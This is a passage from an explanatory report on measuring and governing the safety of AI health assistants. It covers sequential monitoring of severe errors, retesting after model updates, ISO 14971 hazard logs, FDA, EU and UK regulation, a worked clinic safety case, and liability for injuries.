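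### A limit of 10 severe errors in 100,000 answers

Suppose the clinic will accept at most 10 severe errors in 100,000 answers, and assume for now that it finds every severe error. B meets this limit because it makes 10 without a guardrail, but A still makes 20 with its guardrail.

If the clinic waits a year to count errors, patients bear the risk in the meantime. But testing each month's count separately at the usual 5% level creates up to a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year (1 − 0.95¹²).

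A sequential test lets the clinic check after every error without this build-up of false alarms. Abraham Wald, a statistician, developed the method in the 1940s. It compares how well two error rates explain the results so far. Here one is the limit of 10 in 100,000, and the other is 20 in 100,000, which the clinic considers clearly unacceptable. After n answers with x severe errors, the ratio is

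R = 2ˣ × e^(−n ÷ 10,000)

The clinic tracks R, a running measure of the evidence that the rate of severe errors is above the limit. Each severe error doubles R, and every 10,000 answers without one divide it by about 2.7. The clinic investigates when R reaches 5 and pauses the assistant when it reaches 20. If the true rate is within the limit, the chance that R ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however long monitoring lasts.

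| Answers so far | Severe errors expected at the limit | Investigate at | Pause at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| 25,000 | 2.5 | 6 | 8 |
| 50,000 | 5 | 10 | 12 |
| 100,000 | 10 | 17 | 19 |

With no guardrail, A makes 100 severe errors a year, and the test would stop it after about three weeks. An assistant that makes severe errors at three times the limit would run for about four months on average, and A with its guardrail would run for about ten months. Doctors should investigate each severe error as soon as they find it, without waiting for the test, and block the topic if the same fault could harm the next patient.

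The test's main weakness is that it assumes the clinic finds every severe error. If the clinic finds only one in five, an assistant that makes 30 in 100,000 answers will appear to make 6 and look comfortably safe. To correct for this, the clinic has to set its limit at 2 *found* errors in 100,000, and the test then needs five times as many answers. Assistant A with its guardrail could run for more than four years before the test stopped it. The clinic therefore needs to measure the share of errors it finds, for example by planting known errors in the answers it audits.

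### OpenAI's 71% improvement

Very large developers have enough traffic to measure errors too rare for any clinic to measure. OpenAI monitors billions of health messages a week, so even an error that occurs once in a million answers could appear thousands of times. In June 2026, it reported that flagged factual problems had fallen by 71% in two months. This probably means that accuracy improved, but it is weak evidence about severe errors.

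The company didn't publish the rate before or after the 71% fall, which could have been from 10% to 2.9% or from 0.1% to 0.029%. It also didn't publish how severe the problems were or how often its automatic monitor is right. The monitor looks for factual problems, so it can miss an omission in an otherwise accurate answer.

Suppose 100,000 answers contain 2,000 flagged factual problems, of which 5 are severe, and another 15 severe errors are omitted warnings, which the monitor can't detect. If flagged problems of every severity fall by 71%, 580 remain, but total severe errors fall by only 18%, from 20 to about 16.5. If the new model also omits one more vital warning per 20,000 answers, severe errors rise to about 21.5, while the published figure still shows a 71% improvement.

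OpenAI also changed its default model in May, during or close to the two months it compared. The new model may make kinds of error that the monitor is worse at detecting. Measuring severe errors would require physicians to grade random samples of both flagged and unflagged answers, with extra samples from emergencies. OpenAI separately found that physicians saw fewer missed red flags in the new model's answers. That finding is more relevant to omissions, but it came from a much smaller set.

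### What to retest after a change

Evidence about one version of an assistant may not apply to the next. Halfway through the Boston study, the team replaced AMIE's underlying model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash because of delays. Brodeur and colleagues expected little loss of quality. But counted separately, each model had zero stops in only about 50 conversations, which is compatible with a stop rate of up to 6%. Agweyu and colleagues describe their results as a benchmark for one point in time, because newer models will behave differently.

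A new model requires the most retesting. The clinic should rerun its emergency cases, its tests for severe errors and its checks by patient group. It also has to remeasure what share of errors the guardrails and reviewers catch.

Changing an assistant's instructions can alter the balance between missed emergencies and false alarms. Penda adjusted its instructions so that gaps in a patient's history would trigger fewer red alerts. That probably made clinicians more willing to read the alerts, but it can also hide an important gap. After any similar change, the clinic should measure under-triage and over-triage again. Before Doctronic releases a version tuned to approve more renewals, it should rerun the cases that physicians agreed needed a referral and confirm that the system still refers them.

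When the clinic updates its medical sources, it should retest every question that depends on the changed passages, plus a random sample of others, because the search may return different text for those too. Changes to the surrounding software need a shorter test of alerts, access and speed. During the Kenyan trial, for example, a configuration error briefly gave some clinicians in the comparison group access to the tool.

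The clinic can save work by giving the old and new versions the same stored questions and having doctors read the answers where the advice differs. Doctors should also read some answers where the advice matches, since both versions may make the same mistake. In its *Regulatory Relief Process*, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy asks companies for the test cases from their red-teaming, meaning deliberate attempts to make the system fail. It is worth running such cases again after every update and adding new ones that the developer hasn't seen. The new version can then run silently beside the old one for a few weeks.

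None of this works if the developer changes the model without telling the clinic. Michelle Mello, a Stanford health policy researcher quoted by TechTarget, warns that vendors may make major changes after adoption with less scrutiny than the original product received. Utah's agreement requires written approval for changes to Doctronic's plan. The clinic's contract should fix the model version and require notice before any update.

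Frequent updates also weaken the sequential test, because each new version needs its own count. If the developer replaces the model every two months, each version gives only about 17,000 answers. At the highest acceptable error rate, the clinic would expect 1.7 severe errors in that time, but the test wouldn't pause the assistant until the clinic had found 7. A version with twice that error rate would usually be replaced before the test could detect it. The clinic should therefore keep a second count for the service as a whole, and accept an update only when the expected benefit is worth starting again with less evidence.

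## Writing the safety case and meeting regulatory standards

The clinic now has test results, catch rates and a monitoring plan, but it still has to show that together they make the assistant safe enough to use. It can do this with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Medical device makers already gather much of the material for a safety case when they follow ISO 14971, the international standard for managing device risks.

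### The ISO 14971 process

ISO's *Medical devices — Application of risk management to medical devices* (2019) defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. Matrix One's *ISO 14971 Risk Management for Medical Devices*, a software vendor's guide, describes risk management as a repeating process that runs from a written plan to monitoring after release. The manufacturer is responsible for risk management, so in this example B's developer does the work with the clinic's help.

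The developer starts with a plan that states how much risk is acceptable. ISO 14971 requires criteria for acceptable risk but doesn't set the level, so the clinic's severity weight and error limit belong in the plan.

The developer then describes the intended use and any misuse that a reasonable person could foresee, such as parents asking B about their children.

The next step is to list hazards, which are potential sources of harm, and trace how each could reach a patient. An answer that understates urgency is a hazard. It creates a hazardous situation when someone with diabetic ketoacidosis reads it and stays at home, and the harm could be a coma or death. For each such sequence, the developer estimates how severe the harm would be and how likely it is:

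P(harm) = P(hazardous situation) × P(harm, once the situation has arisen)

Suppose B under-triages 6 of the clinic's 1,000 emergencies a year, and 1 in 20 of the under-triaged patients suffers a lasting injury. The estimated harm is 0.3 lasting injuries a year, or about one every three years.

If the estimated risk exceeds the acceptable level in the risk management plan, the developer adds controls. ISO 14971 puts safer design first, followed by protective measures such as red-flag rules, and then warnings and training. The developer has to check that each control works and doesn't create a new risk. For example, a rule that sent everyone with a cough to hospital would create new risks. If the residual risk is still too high and no further control is practicable, the developer can try to show that the benefits outweigh it. The developer also has to judge all the residual risks together,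 since many small risks can add up to a large one. The developer carries out a final review before release, and may have to return to any earlier step in response to reports from actual use.

The hazard log is the running record of this work. Part of B's might look like this:

| Hazard | How it could harm a patient | Main control | How the clinic checks the control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer understates urgency | Someone with a developing emergency stays at home | Red-flag rules | Emergency cases with known answers |
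| Answer omits a drug interaction | Someone on warfarin takes ibuprofen and bleeds | Comparison with the medication list | Planted interactions |
| Parent asks about a child | The child gets an adult dose | Filter that sends the question to a nurse | Old messages about children |
| Developer changes the model | Answers get worse without anyone noticing | Contract that fixes the version | Stored questions, rerun every week |

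Each entry also needs an owner, a date and the severity and probability before and after the control.

### Where a language model strains the process

The process suits a device such as an infusion pump, which has one function and a limited number of ways to fail. A language model will try to answer almost any question, so nobody can list every foreseeable misuse. A conversation that starts with general information about salt can end with advice on salt substitutes. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts that testing every conceivable input may be unreasonable, according to Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026).

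Probability is even harder to estimate. When nobody can estimate it, ISO 14971 lets the manufacturer list the possible consequences and evaluate the risk from those. But a health assistant's wrong answer on nearly any topic could, at worst, lead to death, so rating hazards by their worst consequence would give most entries in the log the same rating and wouldn't show the clinic which to address first.

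The clinic should estimate the overall rate of severe errors by grading whole answers, and use the hazard log to find causes and design controls. Estimating the rate for each hazard separately would require too many answers. Suppose the log has 100 hazards and the clinic divides its limit of 10 severe errors per 100,000 answers equally among them. Each hazard could then cause at most one severe error per million answers, and confirming that by random sampling would take about 3 million answers without that error. Confirming the overall limit would take about 30,000 answers without any severe error.

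Controls are also less dependable in an AI health assistant than in a pump, because an instruction to a model only makes some answers less likely, while a mechanical stop prevents the same movement every time. A warning is even weaker than an instruction. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) reports that, in the FDA's view, an answer that directs the patient to act is no less directive if it adds "talk to your doctor".

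### What the main rules cover

None of the regimes below sets a numerical limit on severe errors. They differ in which assistants they cover and in what they expect of a human reviewer.

| Regime | Assistants outside it | What it expects of human review |
|---|---|---|
| US device rules | Some tools for clinicians and, in practice, general chatbots | Clinicians can check the basis of advice if they have the time and information |
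| EU device rules and AI Act | Software whose maker claims no medical purpose | People can understand the system, override it and stop it |
| UK device rules | Software whose maker claims no medical purpose | The manufacturer shows that its controls work, including any that depend on users |
| NHS standards DCB0129 and DCB0160 | Chatbots that people use on their own | Training and procedures can count as controls |
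| Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI | Chatbots that people use on their own | Trained staff know the tool's limits and report problems |
| World Health Organization | None, but it is only advice | Reviewers may trust the system too much |

### United States

FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (January 2026) is guidance on which tools for clinicians count as medical devices. US law exempts software that meets four conditions. The software must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart tracings, and it must work from medical information such as symptoms and guidelines. It must support a health professional's decision without replacing or directing their judgement. It must also let the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

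A consultation tool could meet all four conditions for a question about long-term blood pressure treatment but fail the last one in an emergency, because the FDA considers clinicians unlikely to have time to check urgent advice. In one FDA example, software that predicts a patient's future risk of a heart attack or similar event can avoid regulation, but the same software is regulated as a device if it predicts the risk over the next 24 hours.

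The guidance warns that time pressure worsens automation bias, but it treats access to the sources and reasoning as enough protection for less urgent decisions. The trial in Pakistan gives reason to doubt this, since physicians with more than 12 minutes per case still did worse when the advice contained errors.

Software that gives recommendations to patients meets the definition of a device, so A and B would both be devices. But if a nurse reads each draft and decides what to send, the developer can argue that the software supports a professional and that its answers to routine questions are exempt. This gives developers an incentive to add a nurse even if the nurse catches no errors, because the review alone could change the product's legal status.

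MedTech Dive reports that general chatbots don't currently fall under the FDA's purview, although many people use them for health advice. The legal definition of a medical device depends on the maker's intended use, and OpenAI states in its terms that its services are not for diagnosis or treatment. The FDA also has a separate policy of not regulating low-risk wellness products, which it updated in January, according to ArentFox Schiff's *FDA Issues Updated Guidance on Low-Risk General Wellness Devices* (2026).

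A US clinic that wants an authorised product may not find one. A government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with some AI but none with generative AI. Innolitics, a consultancy for device makers, says the FDA has cleared one function based on a language model, which UpDoc submitted and the FDA cleared in December 2025. The two counts may differ because, according to Innolitics, the cleared function is conversation added to a fixed protocol.

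FDA is still deciding how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI. *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, its discussion paper from August 2026, proposes no policy and isn't draft guidance. It sets out a two-axis grid that ranks software by how independently it acts and how bad the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. Advice to patients may rank higher than the same advice to doctors because patients are less able to spot mistakes.

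Lenz's *Regulating a Moving Target* (2026) compares the two axes to probability and severity in ISO 14971. The comparison is only partly right, because the first axis measures how much supervision the software has, not how often it is wrong. A and B would occupy the same place on the grid even though A makes ten times as many severe errors. The grid can help the FDA decide how much evidence to demand, but not whether a product is safe. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the FDA's paper doesn't specify the evidence needed for each part of the grid, and that formal policy could be months or years away.

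The evaluation would resemble a clinician's training. In the approach that the law firm Wilson Sonsini describes, a developer would test the finished product on benchmarks for safety, clinical skill and consistency across different conditions, then confirm that it performs well in realistic use. Good results for the underlying model alone would probably not be enough. Innolitics says the safety tests would penalise both under-escalation and over-escalation, so an assistant couldn't pass by sending everyone to hospital.

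The paper's most consequential question, quoted in Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026), is whether the FDA should accept "greater premarket uncertainty" in return for more monitoring. Innolitics argues strongly for this trade because testing before release covers only one version and one group of patients, while monitoring continues after release and can catch failures nobody predicted. It also says the change would save developers money. Lenz notes that the FDA has offered similar trades before but has been reluctant to make them in practice.

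Innolitics is right about surprises, but monitoring detects severe errors only after they reach patients. A clinic that misses most of these errors may take years to notice a problem. A regulator that accepts weaker evidence before release should at least require the developer to show what share of severe errors its monitoring detects.

### European Union

The EU's Medical Device Regulation covers software that its maker intends for medical purposes such as diagnosis or treatment. It doesn't cover a general chatbot whose maker claims no such purpose, even if people ask it medical questions. Software that informs treatment decisions is at least class IIa, the lower of two middle classes, so an independent body has to assess it before sale. If those decisions could cause death or irreversible harm, the software is class III, the highest. On a literal reading, class III would include an assistant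 that tells patients whether to go to hospital.

The regulation requires manufacturers to reduce risks as far as possible without worsening the balance of benefit and risk. This favours trying every reasonable control but doesn't specify how many missed heart attacks are acceptable.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, including most medical AI that needs an independent assessment. Developers must declare how accurate their system is and design it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, reject its output and stop it. The Act doesn't set a minimum for accuracy or for how many errors overseers must catch.

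Lawmakers have delayed these duties. Taylor Wessing, a law firm, reports that the date for AI in medical devices has moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The Act also lists some systems as high-risk by their use, including those for emergency patient triage, and their new date is 2 December 2027. The EU formally adopted the changes in June 2026, according to Leaseurope, a trade association for leasing companies. MedTech Europe, a trade body for the device industry, regrets in *AI Act deal lands* (2026) that medical devices didn't get a single set of rules through existing device law.

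### United Kingdom

UK device law also depends on the maker's intended purpose. Great Britain still uses regulations from 2002 that put much stand-alone software in the lowest risk class, where manufacturers can certify their own products. The regulator has long planned to move some of this software into higher classes.

England's health service adds two standards: DCB0129 for manufacturers of health IT and DCB0160 for the organisations that use it (NHS England, *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*). Manufacturers have to manage clinical risks, keep safety documents and appoint a clinical safety officer. NHS England's *Clinical Safety* lists a risk management plan, a hazard log and a clinical safety case report among the evidence for DCB0129. A developer that has already followed ISO 14971 still has to meet DCB0129 where it applies (Shahidipour, 2026,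 *DCB Standards vs ISO 14971*).

The user's own safety case matters because the same product can be safe in one clinic and dangerous in another. B's developer can't know that the clinic has one nurse on duty on Sunday nights.

Health bodies must "have regard to" the current versions of the standards, which date from 2018. This is a weaker duty than NHS England implies by calling the standards mandatory. A change in the law in July 2025 replaced "have regard to" with "must comply", and another in February 2026 made it possible to bind IT suppliers too. NHS England expects to use these powers when it revises the standards.

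According to BMJ Group, a study concluded that NHS organisations are "systematically failing" to follow digital safety standards. The study left out primary care, so it doesn't show how well clinics like this one comply.

Patient Safety Learning's *We need to act fast to close the NHS AI safety gap* (2025) argues that the standards suit software with fixed, predictable logic. NHS England largely agrees that they don't cover AI adequately, and every focus group in its review named AI governance as a gap. The basic requirement to list hazards, assign owners and argue openly for safety still works for a language model, but the standards lack guidance on error rates that vary and can change with an update.

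### Accreditation and the WHO

In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals and clinics, published voluntary guidance with the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies. They recommend that health organisations set up oversight of their AI tools, test them locally, monitor their quality, train staff and report safety events confidentially. Local testing is sensible, but a small clinic group may not have enough patients or staff to do it well.

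The World Health Organization's 2024 guidance has the widest scope. It covers large multi-modal models, including those behind health chatbots, and its more than 40 recommendations also address patients' own use of chatbots, which most of the other rules don't cover. The WHO warns about automation bias and recommends independent audits after release, with results broken down by type of user. Developers don't have to follow the guidance unless a government adopts it.

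### A safety case for the clinic

A safety case starts with one claim and divides it into smaller ones that evidence can support or refute. Suppose the clinic wants to use B routinely. Its top claim might be:

> The tested version of B, with its guardrail, is safe enough to answer adult patients' questions about their own symptoms and medicines, and leaves them better off than a web search would.

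The table shows the claims beneath it, with invented results. The clinic set the limits before it ran the tests.

| Claim | Evidence | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| B stays within its intended use | The filter sent all 300 test messages about children, pregnancy or chemotherapy to a nurse | At most 1% get through | Met |
| Few severe errors reach patients | B made 2 severe errors in 12,600 answers, and its guardrail stopped 160 of 200 planted errors | At most 10 per 100,000 answers | Not shown |
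| B sends few people to emergency care unnecessarily | It did so in 20 of 2,000 non-urgent cases | At most 2% | Met |
| Patients make better decisions with B | 55% of 270 users chose the right level of care, against 44% of 270 who searched the web | 95% confidence interval for the difference above zero | Met |
| Staff can stop B quickly | Night staff switched it off within 10 minutes in every drill | 15 minutes | Met |

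The second claim fails. Two severe errors in 12,600 answers give an upper bound of 50 per 100,000. The guardrail stopped 80% of the planted errors, but the low end of the confidence interval is about 74%, so the clinic can't rule out

50 × (1 − 0.74) = 13 severe errors per 100,000 answers

B may be much safer than this. Its true rate in this example is 10 before the guardrail and about 2 after it, but the clinic can't know that. Combining two pessimistic figures also makes the result somewhat too cautious. The clinic could have chosen a less cautious method before the test, but switching now would be changing the rules to get the answer it wants. Nurse review might close the gap, but the clinic can't count the review yet because it hasn't measured how many errors its nurses catch.

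One remedy is to test B on 16,400 new questions. If B makes no more than two severe errors, the post-guardrail bound falls to 10. B would have about a 77% chance of passing.

The other remedy is to narrow the claim. Suppose both severe errors came from possible emergencies or high-risk medicines, which the clinic had defined as high-risk topics before testing. Nurses could answer those 6,000 questions a year themselves and leave the other 94,000 to B. In the test, B made no severe errors in about 11,800 answers on ordinary topics, so the upper bound for its share is

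(3 ÷ 11,800) × 94,000 × 0.26 ≈ 6 severe errors a year

If the nurses make one severe error per 5,000 calls, they would add about one more severe error, bringing the total to about 7. That is within the limit, so the evidence supports this restricted service but not the full one.

The clinic should write each remaining doubt next to the claim it weakens. Real severe errors may be harder for the guardrail to catch than planted ones. Patients may describe an emergency in words that the high-risk filter doesn't recognise. Two severe errors are too few to show whether one group of patients, such as those with kidney disease, bears more of the risk. The safety case applies only to the tested version, so it lapses if the developer replaces the model.

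The safety case also has to name who can withdraw the tool. Any nurse should be able to take over a conversation or block a topic. The clinical safety officer should be able to switch off the whole service without asking management, and should have to do so when the count of severe errors reaches the stopping threshold. Restarting it should need agreement from both the safety officer and the medical director. Neither person's bonus should depend on how many questions the tool answers.

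### Fixed limits or judgement by context

Other industries set numerical limits. Aviation regulators expect failures that could destroy an airliner to occur less than about once per billion flight hours. Britain's Health and Safety Executive treats a 1 in 10,000 yearly risk of death as roughly the most an industrial activity should impose on a member of the public. In medicine, the nearest equivalent is the 5% target for missed patients in US trauma care.

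A fixed limit stops a developer from deciding that its results are good enough after seeing them. It also lets clinics compare products and gives patients a promise they can check. Lenz makes part of this case, arguing that the FDA should explain how developers should derive their acceptance criteria before it discusses risk grids and testing methods. Innolitics favours a common exam because reviewers could compare scores across products. Neither proposes a maximum rate of severe errors for health assistants, and no regulator seems to have done so.

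Business groups prefer to judge products by context. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two-axis grid because products range from information for patients to systems that can order treatment. It warns that badly calibrated rules could delay useful tools. Participants in NHS England's focus groups also wanted requirements to vary with risk, but insisted that some remain mandatory.

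A universal limit of 1 dangerous answer in 10,000 would rule out A, even for patients whose only alternative is a more dangerous web search. The number of people injured also depends on how many messages a system handles. At that rate, the clinic would give 10 dangerous answers a year, while a company that handles a billion health messages a week would give 100,000 a week.

A flexible standard lets developers choose a comparison that favors their product. The FDA's paper suggests comparing a device with a median clinician or with a panel whose consensus reflects the standard of care. An assistant could match the median clinician's average score and still miss more heart attacks. A developer could also compare its product with a nurse where nurses do badly and with a web search in all other cases.

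Regulators could avoid most of these problems by requiring the developer or clinic to choose a numerical limit for each use, publish it with the reasons before testing, and report severe errors separately from average quality. The FDA could still reject a limit that was too lax. This would take more work than enforcing one universal limit, but it wouldn't deny patients a tool that is safer than their alternatives.

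### Independent testing

A developer that writes the test, grades the answers and sells the product has a strong interest in its product passing. The FDA asks in its paper whether outside organisations could keep private test sets, grade answers or run parts of the evaluation. Innolitics reports that graders, including language models, should be independent of both the company selling the device and the developer of the underlying model. OpenAI tests its own assistants with its own grader, which wouldn't meet that standard.

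To be useful, a test needs hard cases as well as independence. An outside laboratory could honestly report that every product passed an exam made up of easy questions. A shared private test set of hard cases, plus a sample of local ones, would be more useful and would cost each clinic less than building its own.

The EU requires independent assessment for many medical devices, while DCB0129 relies largely on the manufacturer's own safety officer. According to BMJ Group, the researchers who found poor compliance in the NHS recommend a model that includes centralised assessment. Centralised assessment makes sense for B's general error rate, because dozens of clinics shouldn't each have to measure it. The clinic would still have to test its own filter, staff and emergency procedures.

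### Who is liable for an injury

If an AI health assistant tells someone having a heart attack to wait, and the person dies, the family might sue the developer, the clinic or the nurse who approved the answer. In the United States, a nurse or doctor generally has to provide reasonable care, and it is unclear when relying on a chatbot meets that standard. The developer's contract with the clinic may shift the cost of a claim to the clinic, so the clinic's lawyers should read it before anyone signs.

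Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that provider groups are lobbying the FDA to make technology companies responsible for their devices' safety and performance, because those companies are best equipped to evaluate them. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist quoted by MedTech Dive, divides the responsibility more evenly. She says vendors should make sure their products keep working well, while health care institutions should vet them and use them responsibly.

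The providers have a good argument about the model itself. A nurse can't inspect its training or find an error that occurs once in 10,000 answers, and reviewers in experiments missed many planted errors even when these were far more common. Making the nurse liable for every answer would protect the developer from claims without making patients much safer. But the developer can't control a clinic that ignores warnings, uses B for children or gives one nurse 60 drafts to check in an hour. Whoever had control over the fault that caused the injury should be liable. The FDA can influence liability by deciding who must test and monitor a device, but most injury claims go to state courts.

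New EU product liability rules make it easier to sue developers. They apply to products sold from 9 December 2026 and treat software as a product. An injured patient has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the developer was careless. If technical complexity makes the proof excessively difficult, a court can presume part of it.

A safety case may become evidence in court. A document that accepts up to 10 severe errors a year could look callous after someone has died from one of them, so a cautious lawyer might advise the clinic not to write down a number. But omitting the number wouldn't prevent any of those errors, and it would make it harder for the clinic to show that it had compared the risk with its patients' alternatives and decided in advance when to stop using the assistant.
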